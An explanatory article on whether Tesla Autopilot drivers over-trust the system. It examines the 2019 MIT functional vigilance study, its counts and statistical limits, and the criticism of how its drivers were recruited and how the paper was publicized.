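# Whether drivers over-trust Tesla Autopilot, and whether its imperfections keep them attentive

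## What Autopilot asks of the driver, and what counts as over-trust

Tesla Autopilot, released in October 2015, is a driver-assistance system that steers a car within its lane and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. The driver remains responsible for the car at all times and must take over whenever the system makes a mistake or meets something it cannot handle. Researchers and regulators disagree about how well people supervise the system, and especially about whether they stop watching it because it drives well most of the time. In 2019 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that the Autopilot drivers it had recorded did not over-trust the system to a degree that harmed their supervision, and suggested that the system's frequent errors might be the reason. Judging that claim requires knowing what the driver's job involves and having a definition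 of over-trust strict enough to test.

### Level 2 automation on a highway trip

The standards body SAE International publishes a scale of driving automation from 0 to 5. Autopilot is at Level 2, or partial automation. In a letter to Tesla, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, described a Level 2 feature as one that can control steering and speed at the same time in some circumstances (NHTSA, 2023). The driver must supervise at all times and remains fully responsible. A Level 1 system, such as adaptive cruise control, controls only steering or speed. A Level 3 system monitors the road under set conditions, and the driver may look away until it signals them to take over.

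NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the summary that closed a long investigation of Autopilot, describes the system as Traffic-Aware Cruise Control and Autosteer used at the same time. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control keeps a set speed or a set gap behind the car in front, and Autosteer keeps the car in its lane.

Tesla's *Autosteer*, a page of the Model 3 owner's manual, explains how to switch the system on. With the headlights set to on or automatic and the car travelling between 18 and 85 mph, the driver presses a scroll button on the steering wheel once or twice, depending on a setting. (Some older cars use a stalk.) A chime sounds, a grey steering-wheel icon on the touchscreen turns blue, and a brief message reminds the driver to pay attention and be ready to take over at any time.

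When Autopilot is on, the driver's job changes from controlling the car to checking it. Tesla requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel the whole time. Some of the behaviour they need to check is subtle. When the cameras can't detect the lane markings, Autosteer may steer by following the vehicle ahead, and near guard rails it may keep the car away from the centre of the lane. The driver has to decide whether this is harmless or the start of a mistake.

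Tesla's *About Autopilot*, another manual page, lists sharp curves, heavy rain, glare from oncoming headlights and dividers that block the cameras' view among the conditions that are difficult for Autopilot, and says the list is incomplete. The driver may get no warning when the system handles a stretch of road badly. Tesla tells owners that Autopilot is not a collision warning or avoidance system, and that they should never depend on it to slow the car adequately. The only signal may be what the driver sees through the windscreen, such as a truck standing in the lane while the car isn't slowing for it. Someone steering by hand notices drift while correcting it, but someone supervising Autopilot has to notice in time that the system hasn't made a correction.

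The driver can cancel Autosteer and take over by pressing the brake, pressing the scroll button, or turning the wheel hard enough to override the motor. After a turn of the wheel, cruise control may stay on, depending on the same one-press or two-press setting. The car then holds its speed while the driver alone steers, which can be dangerous if the driver doesn't realize Autosteer is off. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a longer account of the same investigation, describes crashes in which drivers had apparently switched Autosteer off this way by accident.

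A *disengagement* occurs when the driver or the car switches Autopilot off. The car does so if, for example, the driver unbuckles the seatbelt, exceeds 85 mph or ignores repeated reminders to hold the wheel. An *intervention* is any act by the driver that corrects or overrides the system. It does not always end in a disengagement. For example, a driver who finds Autopilot too slow can press the accelerator, and the car returns to its set speed when the driver releases the pedal.

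A raw count of disengagements is a poor measure of how often Autopilot fails, partly because of Tesla's design. When a driver steered briefly, the other manufacturers' Level 2 systems that NHTSA tested suspended lane centring and then resumed it automatically. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched off, which the agency thought could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. A small nudge around a pothole therefore counts as a disengagement in a Tesla but might not in another make. Drivers also switch the system off for ordinary reasons, such as leaving the highway.

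### Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and what Tesla sells now

Tesla's more capable package, Full Self-Driving (FSD), attempts to drive all the way to a destination, stopping at traffic lights, making left and right turns, and handling junctions and roundabouts. Despite its name, it is also a Level 2 system, and the driver has the same duty to supervise it. Autopilot is meant for fewer kinds of road. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), a filing with the regulator, describes Autosteer on its own as intended for controlled-access highways, which drivers enter and leave by ramps. Drivers can still switch it on elsewhere, at restricted speeds.

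The main dates are these:

- October 2015: Tesla releases the first Autopilot software.
- April 2019: Autopilot becomes standard equipment on new Teslas.
- October 2020: Tesla gives a small group of US owners a test version, FSD Beta, that works on local roads. By November 2022 every North American owner who has bought the option can use it.
- April 2024: Tesla replaces the word "Beta" with "Supervised".
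- January 2026: Tesla drops Autosteer from the standard equipment of new cars in the United States and Canada.

The last change took effect on 23 January, according to electrive's *Autopilot debate* (2026). *Tesla Pivots to Full-Service Driving in US, Canada* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax the same day, reported that Tesla's order pages offered new cars with only Traffic-Aware Cruise Control and that the company would soon offer FSD only by subscription, at $99 a month. By September 2026, FSD (Supervised) was the only option for American buyers who wanted a new Tesla to steer itself. Tesla still uses the Full Self-Driving name in the United States but now calls the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, as Lambert reported in October in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026).

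Much of the research on Autopilot concerns a product that Tesla no longer sells on new cars in its home market, but most owners had it. Tesla's finance chief said in October 2025 that only 12% of customers had paid for FSD, according to Newsmax.

The name "Autopilot" may contribute to over-trust. The California DMV ruled in December 2025 that it was a misleading term for a driver-assistance system, and announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using the word in its marketing in California. Tesla has since sued the department, electrive reported. NHTSA had complained in 2024 that the word suggests the driver is not in control and may "invite drivers to overly trust the automation". That is plausible, but the agency gave no measurement of what drivers took the word to mean.

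### How the car checks on the driver

From the start, Tesla checked for a driver by measuring torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. As Autosteer turns the wheel, a resting hand resists slightly, and the car detects that resistance. In an older Model 3 manual, Tesla says a very light turn of the wheel also works if it is too weak to override Autosteer. If the car detects neither for a while, a blue light flashes on the touchscreen and a message to hold the wheel appears. The warnings then escalate, and a driver who keeps ignoring them loses Autopilot for the rest of the drive.

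This test makes mistakes in both directions. Cristovao points out in *Tesla adds Driver Monitoring System, DMS to Model 3 and Model Y*, an article on an enthusiast site, that the car sometimes alerts drivers who are watching the road with their hands on the wheel, because they are applying too little force. In 2018 Tesla changed the alert from "Hold Steering Wheel" to "Apply light force to steering wheel" to clarify what the sensor needed and reduce the number of alerts, according to release notes in Not Tesla App's *Statistics Overview*.

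The opposite mistake, in which an inattentive driver passes the torque test, matters more for safety. A driver can pass with one hand on the wheel while looking at a phone. NHTSA found that drivers had crashed with Autopilot on even though they met Tesla's criteria for driver engagement. It called Tesla an industry outlier for pairing a weak check on the driver with such a permissive system.

A camera can check attention more directly than a torque check can. Tesla later began using the cabin camera in the rear-view mirror to monitor whether the driver seems attentive, and in 2024 it let the camera replace the torque check for FSD in cars that have one. Many cars with Autosteer have no cabin camera. *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, Tesla's page for owners about a December 2023 recall, distinguishes cars with a cabin camera from older ones without. Two people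 who both "use Autopilot" may therefore be supervised quite differently, depending on the year of the car and its software.

That recall covered about two million cars and was a software update. Tesla made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks for use away from controlled-access highways, and began suspending the feature for drivers who repeatedly fail to show that they are in charge. Tesla said in its filing that it did not agree with the regulator's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation. In April 2024 NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. Any study of Autopilot drivers therefore measures their behavior under whatever reminders their cars were giving them. Month-long trials have examined the effects of such reminders separately.

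### Trust, reliance and attention

Trust is a driver's belief that Autopilot will do what the situation needs, held while knowing that it might not. Reliance is the choice to use the system, such as by switching it on or leaving it on through roadworks. Attention is the behaviour of looking at the road and taking in what is there.

Trust in Autopilot and inattention often go together, but they don't have to. A driver can feel sure that Autopilot will hold its lane for the next ten miles and still watch the road, from habit or because a single misjudgment could cause a crash. Another driver may think poorly of the system and read a text message anyway. People also read text messages in cars with no automation, so a comparison with manual driving is needed to show whether Autopilot contributed to a driver's inattention.

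*Over-trust* means relying on a system more than its reliability justifies. The definition is about reliance because a mistaken belief puts nobody at risk unless it changes what the driver does. *Complacency* means monitoring an automated system less than its failure rate and the stakes require. Someone who uses Autopilot on a winding road with faded markings may be over-trusting it even while watching every bend closely. A driver who looks at a phone for ten seconds while using Autopilot is complacent, even on a dry, well-marked highway where Tesla intends the system to be used.

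When Tesla admitted owners to FSD Beta, it warned them that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and told them not to become complacent. The message appears in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of Tesla users. Suryana and colleagues treat over-reliance as a cause of reduced attention and more distraction. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but researchers can test it only if they measure reliance and attention separately.

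Neither definition sets a numerical threshold, so two researchers can watch the same recording, agree on every glance, and still disagree about whether the driver was watching enough. To judge whether a driver is complacent, they need to know how often the system fails on that kind of road, how quickly the driver must respond when it does, and how bad a late response would be. At 70 mph, a car travels about 500 feet during a five-second look away, which may do no harm on an empty, straight road but may kill someone if there is a queue of traffic ahead.

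Outcomes don't show whether drivers over-trusted Autopilot either. Many complacent drivers get home safely, and an attentive driver may be unable to avoid a hazard that appears less than two seconds before impact. NHTSA concluded in 2024 that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. This is close to an official finding of over-trust, but NHTSA partly inferred what drivers believed from crashes and the car's design.

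### What field evidence can detect

Evidence about Autopilot drivers on real roads comes in five main kinds:

- Recordings of ordinary driving, made with cameras and instruments in people's cars, can detect where drivers look, what their hands do and when they take over.
- Observed drives, in which researchers accompany or film drivers on a chosen route, can detect how different people handle the same roads and the same system errors.
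- Interviews can detect what drivers believe about the system and how they explain their own lapses.
- Surveys can detect how common a belief, or a habit that people will admit to, is among a large number of owners.
- Crash files, which include vehicle data and sometimes video, can detect whether the driver braked or steered and how long the hazard had been in view.

Suryana and colleagues analyzed 103 interviews with drivers, averaging 78 minutes each. The researchers had found the drivers mostly through Tesla groups on sites such as Reddit and Discord, and then through those drivers' referrals. Such drivers can describe the system in detail, but they are probably more enthusiastic about it than the average owner.

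Crash files have a different weakness, since they contain only the drives that went wrong. Turning them into a crash rate requires a complete count of crashes, which NHTSA found Tesla doesn't have. The company mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. Recordings of ordinary driving have the opposite problem. They capture thousands of uneventful miles, but a modest sample may include no serious crashes and can easily miss a lapse that is rare but deadly.

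## What the 2019 MIT study measured and found

In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, published in April 2019, Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT used recordings of ordinary driving to examine thousands of moments when Autopilot switched off. They identified more than 8,000 that could have led to harm and judged whether the driver had acted in time. They found no late or missed responses.

### The cars, the cameras and the drivers

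The recordings come from a larger project. *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2017) describes its equipment and procedures. The project is a naturalistic driving study, which means it records ordinary driving with no set tasks. Earlier studies of this kind focused on the seconds around crashes and near-crashes. The MIT team wanted to study whole trips, including the long uneventful stretches in which a car steers itself.

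The team equipped 29 cars, 23 of them Tesla Model S and Model X cars and the rest Volvos, Range Rovers and Cadillacs. Some volunteers borrowed a car from MIT for about four weeks, after background checks and a training session. Others let MIT install the equipment in their own cars and drove with it for more than a year. The Tesla drivers owned their cars, according to *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say* (della Cava, 2018). MIT's training session covered the Volvo and Cadillac systems but not Autopilot, so the Tesla drivers had learned to use Autopilot the way owners usually do.

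A computer in the trunk started recording whenever the car switched on. Three or four cameras filmed the driver's face, the driver's body, the road ahead and, in some cars, the instrument panel. The computer also stored sound, position, acceleration and the messages on the car's internal network, which helped the team work out when a driver was using Autopilot. Software lined up the video and the car's data at 30 frames a second, so a reviewer could see the road, the driver and the state of the car at the same instant.

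The team's analysis excluded trips under 30 seconds, trips by anyone who hadn't signed a consent form, and trips that a participant asked the team to remove. Allowing removals protects volunteers' privacy, but it also lets a driver withdraw an embarrassing recording.

MIT recruited volunteers through flyers, forums, social networks, referrals and word of mouth, and paid each car's main driver for time spent on installation, maintenance and questionnaires. It began enrolling Tesla owners around Boston in February 2016, and after 13 months it had 17 Teslas and over 100,000 miles of data. Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues gave an early description of these owners in *Considering the Human Across Levels of Automation*. Thirteen owners completed a questionnaire. Their average age was 46.5, 12 were men, and only six had learned about Autopilot from the owner's manual.

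A commenter under Rei's *MIT Study*, a summary of the results on the technology site Slashdot, claimed to be a participant who had answered a flyer at a Tesla service centre and had driven with the cameras since September 2016. The commenter said they remembered the cameras, and paid extra attention because of them, perhaps 1% of the time. This is a single unverified comment, and people can't reliably recall how often they forgot something. But it suggests that drivers get used to being filmed over a year or more, which is one advantage of such a long study.

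Della Cava reported that by May 2018 the Tesla group had grown to 34 owners in 22 cars, including couples who shared a car. The 2019 analysis used 21 cars. Sixteen had Tesla's first generation of Autopilot hardware and five had the second, according to passages from the paper that a forum member copied into *FSD email from Tesla (April 5, 2019)*, a thread on the Tesla Motors Club site. The result therefore probably comes from about 30 people, although they drove many miles.

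### How the team judged each disengagement

The team measured what it called *functional vigilance*, the ability to notice critical signals and to choose well when to drive by hand and when to supervise the automation. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats* quotes the definition. A critical signal is anything that should prompt the driver to act, such as a stopped car in the lane. A driver who looks away from an empty road can still be functionally vigilant if they look back and act in time when something happens.

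To apply the measure, the team worked through the recordings in three steps:

1. **Select the disengagements.** The drivers had used Autopilot in 26,638 separate stretches. The team set aside disengagements that were hard to judge from video, namely those that happened when the sun was below the horizon. That left 18,928.
2. **Look for a tricky situation.** Annotators decided whether each disengagement involved a challenging scenario that could have led to harm. Examples include curves, other cars and driving too close to a wall beside the lane, according to MobileSyrup's *MIT study determines Tesla drivers remain vigilant when using Autopilot* (2019). A driver who switched Autopilot off to take an exit on a quiet road would not count.
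3. **Judge the response.** For each tricky situation, several people assessed when the driver responded relative to the critical signal, and kept going until they agreed.

A response was *anticipatory* if the driver acted before the situation became a problem, for example by taking the wheel before a bend that the driver knows Autopilot handles badly. If the driver waits until the car drifts towards the barrier and then immediately steers it back, the response is *timely*. If the driver notices the drift only after a passenger shouts, the response is late, and if the driver never notices, the signal is missed.

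The commenter on Slashdot described the same kind of anticipation. This driver had learned that Autopilot handled hill crests poorly, and said this accounted for many of the disengagements. On highways, the driver watched for stopped cars, construction zones and exits.

The method relies heavily on the annotators' judgment of what the critical signal was, when it appeared and how quickly a driver should have reacted. The authors acknowledged in the abstract that this annotation was subjective. The annotators worked until they all agreed, which produced a single verdict for each event and should have removed careless errors. This process also hides how often they disagreed at first, which would have shown how difficult the judgments were.

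The verdict depended on when the driver responded, not on how long the driver had been looking away. This is a little surprising given the project's original aims. In 2017, Fridman and colleagues argued that annotating selected episodes by hand was no longer enough to understand behaviour such as where drivers look over thousands of miles of Autopilot use. They still saw value in manual annotation, but they planned to have software classify every frame of video. The 2019 result comes from human annotation of selected episodes.

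The procedure also tests whether drivers take back control in time but not whether they should have switched Autopilot on, which is another part of functional vigilance. There are hints that some shouldn't have. Seven of the 13 owners whom Seppelt and colleagues surveyed reported using Autopilot in rain or snow, which the manual said made it perform worse. Della Cava reported that drivers used it most at highway speeds, but that the next largest cluster of use was between 25 and 45 mph. Some of that may have been in slow highway traffic, where Autopilot is meant to be used, and some may have been on ordinary streets.

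### What the counts add up to

The 21 cars covered 323,384 miles, of which 112,427 (34.8%) were on Autopilot. The team annotated 18,928 disengagements. Of these, 8,729 (about 46%) involved a tricky situation, and the rest were presumably routine.

The abstract gives only the overall finding, that drivers were functionally vigilant "in all cases". The breakdown below comes from two summaries published when the paper came out, with the percentages from Rei and some of the counts from MobileSyrup. The approximate counts are calculated from the percentages.

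| Driver's response | Share | Number of situations |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | 90.6% | 7,869 |
| Timely | 4.5% | about 390 |
| Other | 4.9% | about 425 |
| Late or missed | 0% | 0 |

MobileSyrup said that in 813 cases the driver had to correct the situation rapidly. If Rei's percentages are right, that description is wrong, because 813 is 9.4% of the total and only 4.5% of responses were timely. The 813 must combine "timely" with "other". Rei's summary doesn't define "other", which is the larger of the two categories and covers nearly one in twenty tricky situations. The researchers judged drivers to be vigilant in every case, so they evidently didn't regard the "other" responses as failures.

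The total number of tricky situations also differs between accounts, with 8,729 in the abstract and 8,682 in Rei. The difference of 47 matches the number of cases that MobileSyrup attributed to the car, so the smaller total probably leaves out disengagements that the car initiated. The percentages support this, since 7,869 is 90.6% of 8,682 but only 90.1% of 8,729. If so, the table omits cases that are particularly informative about attention, because the driver hadn't chosen the moment. The abstract's conclusion appears to cover these cases too, but it doesn't say how quickly those drivers responded.

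Drivers faced a tricky situation every 9.2 miles on average, according to the paper's figure in the passages in *FSD email from Tesla (April 5, 2019)*. Dividing all 112,427 Autopilot miles by the 8,729 tricky situations gives one every 13 miles, but that makes them look rarer than they were, because the team annotated only daytime disengagements. The paper's figure is consistent with counting only daytime miles. It implies about 80,000 of them, or 71% of the Autopilot total, and the team annotated 71% of the stretches of Autopilot use.

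Drivers disengaged Autopilot in circumstances the annotators considered risky about once every 9.2 miles, or every nine minutes at 60 mph. This rate depends on the drivers' caution as well as the system's ability, so it doesn't measure how often Autopilot made dangerous errors. In nine cases out of ten, the driver took over before there was a problem, and nobody knows whether Autopilot would have handled the situation safely.

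The study found no late responses, but the true rate could still be above zero. If late responses happen with probability *p* in each tricky situation, the chance of seeing none in *n* situations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5%, the usual threshold, gives a *p* of about 3/*n*. With 8,682 situations, the data are compatible with a rate of up to about one late response in 2,900 situations, or one in 27,000 miles of daytime Autopilot driving. This rate is low, and a late response doesn't always lead to a crash. But the calculation assumes the situations are independent, and they all came from the same small group of drivers, so the real uncertainty is greater.

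### What the authors concluded, and the limits they stated

Fridman and colleagues reported two main results. Drivers "elect to use Autopilot for a significant percent of their driven miles", and they "do not appear to over-trust the system" enough to cause "significant functional vigilance degradation" while they supervise it.

As worded, the over-trust result allows for drivers who trust Autopilot too much, so long as their trust doesn't noticeably damage their supervision, which the team defined by its own measure. Someone who believed that Autopilot could avoid any collision, but took over promptly out of habit, would fit the conclusion. The over-trust result also depends on the result about how much drivers used Autopilot. If they had hardly used it, their good responses would show little about trust, because people who distrust a system tend to leave it off.

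The authors listed five limits on their findings:

- The findings can't show whether Autopilot is safe, because a statistical analysis of crash risk would need far more data. The Drive noted that the dataset contained no crashes at all.
- They may not apply to other drivers or to other versions of Autopilot.
- They leave out challenging scenarios in which nobody disengaged Autopilot.
- They depend on people's judgments about critical signals.
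- They don't imply that systems for managing the driver's attention are unnecessary. Such systems might still be very useful.

According to The Drive, the authors also called the owners "tech savvy", noted that the sample had no high-risk groups such as teenage drivers, and acknowledged that problems might emerge over longer periods.

For the question of over-trust, the most serious of these limits is that the study left out scenarios without a disengagement. A driver might be reading a message when the car ahead brakes sharply. If Autopilot slows in time and the driver never looks up, the driver has failed to supervise it, but the annotators would never see this because Autopilot stayed on. They would have seen the inattention if Autopilot had failed to slow and the driver had grabbed the wheel at the last second.

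Drivers initiated nearly all the disengagements in the study. In the interim results that della Cava reported, the car initiated only 0.5% of almost 20,000. A driver who takes over has usually noticed a reason to, so the team mostly studied moments when drivers were already paying attention. The result is strong evidence that these drivers often foresaw trouble, but much weaker evidence that they seldom missed it.

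The 0.5% figure suggests that few drivers ignored the warnings until the system shut off. Della Cava took it as a sign that the group wasn't abusing Autopilot, because abuse would have triggered warnings and made the car hand back control. But an inattentive driver can pass the steering-wheel check, so a lack of forced disengagements is little evidence of where people were looking.

The limit on versions matters because the researchers suggested that frequent tricky situations may have kept the drivers alert. If that is right, drivers could be less attentive with a more reliable Autopilot. Most of the cars had first-generation hardware, and Rei noted that most of the miles were on older software.

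The researchers also raised the possibility that a minority of drivers misuse the system, and that there might be enough of them to outweigh the vigilance of everyone else across the fleet. A study of this size could easily miss them. Suppose the final analysis included 34 drivers, as the project did in 2018, and none was habitually complacent. Even if MIT had chosen those drivers at random from all Tesla owners, the result would be compatible, by the same 5% threshold, with up to 8% of owners being complacent. But the drivers were volunteers, and owners who agree to have three cameras in their car for a year may well be more careful than average.

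## Why the MIT result is disputed

The absence of late responses surprised the MIT researchers too. Business Insider quotes them as writing that the results "do not align with the prediction of prior literature on human monitoring of automation". Critics suspected that the method, the choice of drivers or the lead author's sympathies had produced the result. They questioned what the numbers can show, how the paper reached the public and how Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, used it. The researchers had stated most of the methodological limits themselves, so the dispute is largely about how much those limits matter.

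### Hazards that leave no trace

Because the MIT team judged only disengagements, a hazard that the driver never noticed and that passed harmlessly gave the annotators nothing to judge.

Suppose, hypothetically, that drivers on Autopilot meet 1,000 hazards. They notice 950 and take over every time. They miss the other 50, and in 49 of those cases Autopilot handles the hazard or it goes away by itself. In the last case the car starts to go wrong and the driver takes over late. These drivers missed 5% of the hazards, but the annotators would see only 951 disengagements, one of them late, and report a rate of about 0.1%, which understates the inattention almost fiftyfold.

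More generally, let *m* be the share of hazards that drivers miss, and *q* the share of those misses that end in a late takeover. If drivers take over whenever they notice a hazard, the share of late responses in the recordings is

*mq* / (1 − *m* + *mq*).

When *m* is small, this is close to *m* times *q*. The method can estimate that product, but it can't distinguish a driver who rarely misses anything from one who misses a lot but whose car usually copes.

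The MIT data count against the 5% example. At the example's rate of one late response per 951 disengagements, the 8,729 tricky situations should have included about nine. If the situations were independent, the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 10,000. So either the drivers missed fewer hazards than in the example, or a smaller share of their misses ended in a late takeover. Nobody knows how often a miss ends that way. If one in 50 does, the MIT result is compatible with drivers missing up to 1.7% of hazards. If one in 500 does, they could have missed up to 15%.

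A Tesla driver in Utah had been looking at her phone and had paid no attention to the driving for 80 seconds when her car hit a stopped fire truck at 60 mph, according to della Cava. If the truck had been in the next lane and she had looked up in time for her exit, the MIT method would have counted only a routine disengagement.

The best reply is that functional vigilance means responding when a response matters, so a driver who overlooks a hazard that the car handles hasn't failed that test. This is a fair defence of the result as worded, but a weaker one against the charge of over-trust. A driver looking at a phone doesn't know whether the car will cope with the next hazard, and takes the same risk whether or not it does.

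Research that looked for danger directly also provides some support. NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* recorded five minor crashes, with no injuries or visible damage, and 66 near-crashes. It found no statistical relationship between how often these happened and how much of the automation was switched on. Drivers' behaviour was consistent with active supervision. They responded to the cars' requests to intervene, and none of those requests was associated with a crash or near-crash. A separate analysis of longer drives gave similar results.

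That is useful evidence because a driver can have a near-crash without switching the system off. But the NHTSA study covered Level 2 features in general, and 71 events are too few to rule out a moderate change in risk. A near-crash count also leaves out hazards that the driver missed but the car handled smoothly.

The MIT recordings would have allowed a more direct test. Annotators could have picked hazards from the forward camera alone, without knowing whether anyone disengaged Autopilot, and only then checked what the driver was doing. That way, they would also have counted the missed hazards. Researchers in the same programme later studied where drivers look, and Loveday (2021) covered that work for a car news site in *New Tesla Autopilot Attention Study*.

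### What zero failures can rule out

Missy Cummings, a Duke University professor who has advised NHTSA, called the study "deeply flawed" and criticized its methods and its small sample. The sample seems large at first, since 8,729 situations would be enough to put the true rate of late responses below about 1 in 2,900 if they were independent. A commenter on Rei's summary had asked for such a margin of error, objecting that nobody should believe a flat 0% without one.

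The trouble is that the 8,729 situations came from about 30 people. If one person tends to be alert and another careless, the hundredth situation from the same driver adds less information than the first situation from a new driver. Statisticians adjust for this with a *design effect*. If each driver contributes *k* situations, and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes for the same driver, then *n* situations are worth about

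*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With the 34 drivers that the project had in 2018, *k* is about 257. Even a small correlation then weakens the bound considerably:

| Correlation within a driver (*ρ*) | Equivalent number of independent situations | Highest late-response rate compatible with zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,729 | 1 in 2,900 |
| 0.01 | about 2,450 | 1 in 820 |
| 0.05 | about 630 | 1 in 210 |
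| 0.20 | about 170 | 1 in 56 |

These figures are rough, because the correction works less well when there are no failures. The study's data also can't be used to estimate *ρ*, because no driver was ever late and so the data show no differences in lateness between drivers. But 1 in 2,900 is clearly the most favourable figure available.

The same data are good evidence that the drivers in the study weren't habitually late to respond, at least in the situations the study could detect. If one of them had responded late in 2% of tricky situations, the chance of never observing that driver respond late over 257 situations would be about half of one percent.

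The MIT study is much weaker evidence about kinds of driver who may not have been in the sample. If 2% of Tesla owners were habitually careless, a random group of 34 would include none of them about half the time. The 8% upper limit on the share of careless drivers also assumes there were 34 drivers. If each of the 21 cars had only one, the limit rises to 13%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 drivers, however many miles each drove.

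A minority of that size could matter. If 2% of owners responded late in one out of every 20 tricky situations, and everyone else was never late, one response in 1,000 would be late across all owners. That is nearly three times the highest rate that the MIT figures appear to allow, yet a study of 34 drivers would have an even chance of finding no late responses.

The absence of crashes is even weaker evidence. If, for illustration, drivers using Autopilot crashed once per 500,000 miles, the expected number of crashes over the study's roughly 112,500 Autopilot miles would be 0.225, and the chance of having none would be *e*^−0.225, or about 80%. If the crash rate were twice as high, the chance of no crashes would still be 64%. At the lower rate, the team would have needed about 1.5 million miles for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

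A reasonable defense is that the MIT study examined tricky situations because its recordings contained thousands of them, whereas crashes are too rare to study with a fleet of 21 cars. The study made no claim about crash risk, so the calculation is a problem mainly for people who cite the study as evidence about crashes.

### Who volunteered, and whether the cameras changed them

Edward Niedermeyer, who wrote the critique in The Drive, objects most strongly to how MIT recruited its drivers. He says the project found them through forums such as Tesla Motors Club, where the culture is intensely pro-Tesla and many members own the company's shares. He argues that such volunteers would probably "perform" safe driving in a study that could vindicate Tesla's best-known feature.

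The recruitment was far from random, but Niedermeyer has less evidence for his other claims. Forums were only one of the ways Fridman and colleagues found people, and they don't name the forums. A self-described participant who commented on Slashdot had answered a flyer. Niedermeyer gives no figure for how many of the drivers owned shares.

It is also unclear from the volunteers alone which way their enthusiasm would bias the result. Tesla fans may want the study to go well, but they may also be the people most inclined to believe that Autopilot can handle anything. If so, good supervision among them is more impressive than it would be in a random group. Forum readers may also know more about the system's failures than other owners do, which would make them better supervisors.

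Another Slashdot commenter made a simpler point about selection: anyone who agrees to join such a study must be comfortable with surveillance. The researchers probably couldn't have corrected for that without recording people who refused. The consent rules may have narrowed the group further, because the data excluded trips by a teenager or friend who borrowed the car without signing a form.

Being filmed may also have changed how drivers behaved. MIT put labels on the windows to warn passengers and other drivers about the recording, and these would have reminded the owner too. But the team kept the visible equipment small, hid the cables behind the trim and put the computer in the trunk. Drivers probably did forget about the cameras for long periods, as the participant on Slashdot reported, since few people can keep up an act for a year of commuting. Still, a driver who remembered the camera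 only when about to pick up a phone might leave the phone alone, which would change what the study recorded.

One of Niedermeyer's objections appears to be mistaken. He says MIT tilted the data towards careful driving by checking its short-term participants' criminal and driving records and training them more thoroughly than a normal buyer would be. MIT did screen and train these participants, but they borrowed MIT's own cars, and their training covered Volvo and Cadillac systems, not Autopilot. The Tesla drivers were owners using their own cars, as Niedermeyer says a paragraph later. Judging from the project's design, it is very likely that none of the screened drivers were in the Autopilot analysis. If so, the Autopilot group was closer to ordinary owners than the objection suggests.

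### Judgment by eye, and old versions of Autopilot

Business Insider reports that a response counted as late if the driver took more than one second to react to the potentially dangerous situation. At 60 mph, a car covers 88 feet in that time. How strict this standard is depends on when the timing starts.

Some hazards have a clear starting point, such as brake lights coming on, but others develop gradually, such as a lane marking that fades or a truck that drifts towards the car. Two careful annotators might place the start of a gradual hazard a second apart, which is enough to turn a late response into a timely one. An annotator who has just watched the driver grab the wheel may also decide, in hindsight, that the hazard became apparent just before that.

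Researchers can guard against this by having one group mark when each hazard appears, using only video of the road, and a second group mark when the driver responds, using only video of the driver. The response time is the difference between the two marks. Requiring annotators to agree, as MIT did, doesn't remove a bias they all share.

The complete absence of slow responses is a little suspicious. Reaction times vary, so several hundred real surprises would normally produce some responses that took longer than a second. Part of the explanation is that drivers had anticipated about nine in ten of the situations. That leaves a little over 800 in which they hadn't clearly done so. If the annotators wrongly marked one in a hundred of those responses as timely, about eight were late, or roughly 1 in 1,100 of all tricky situations.

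So errors of judgment by the annotators could easily undermine the claim that drivers were never late. But to overturn the weaker claim that drivers were seldom late, the annotators would have had to misread thousands of recordings in which the driver had apparently taken over before there was any trouble.

Most of the cars in the study had first-generation hardware, and Tesla was introducing a third generation by the time the paper came out. The result may therefore not apply to newer cars, even if it was correct for the cars studied. Any study that follows drivers for years will have this problem with a product that changes through software updates.

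Niedermeyer predicted that vigilance would decline as Autopilot improved and its users grew more familiar with it. This is plausible, but he has no measurements to support it. Many owners in the MIT study drove with the cameras for over a year, so the team could have looked for a decline by comparing each driver's first months with their last. A decline could have meant that drivers were becoming complacent or that they were forgetting the cameras, and it would have been hard to tell which, but steady vigilance would have been evidence against both.

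### Publicity, peer review and motive

The authors released the paper as a preprint on an MIT website, without peer review. Musk soon publicized it on Twitter. According to The Drive, he quoted it "extremely selectively" to suggest that drivers maintain "a high degree of functional vigilance", and left out the authors' warnings against broad conclusions about safety.

MIT's own summary was more cautious. It described "drivers in this dataset", who "appear to maintain a relatively high degree of functional vigilance", according to the text a user copied into a Tesla Motors Club thread. The thread's title, *MIT study shows humans remain vigilant on Autopilot*, omits all of those qualifications. Niedermeyer accepts that the selective quotation wasn't the researchers' fault, but thinks they should have anticipated it.

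Musk's use of the paper was also in some tension with his own earlier remarks, reproduced by The Drive, that serious accidents on Autopilot almost always involved experienced users and that the issue was mostly complacency. The paper's findings and his remarks could both be true if most drivers supervise well and a few gradually stop, but in that case the study offers little reassurance about those few.

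Anima Anandkumar, then director of research at the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that Fridman should have submitted the study for peer review before seeking press coverage. The Drive reports that Fridman blocked her on Twitter for suggesting it. He also blocked Alex Roy, who had asked pointed questions about the research. Fridman asked Tesla-friendly forums to recommend "objective" journalists to cover the paper.

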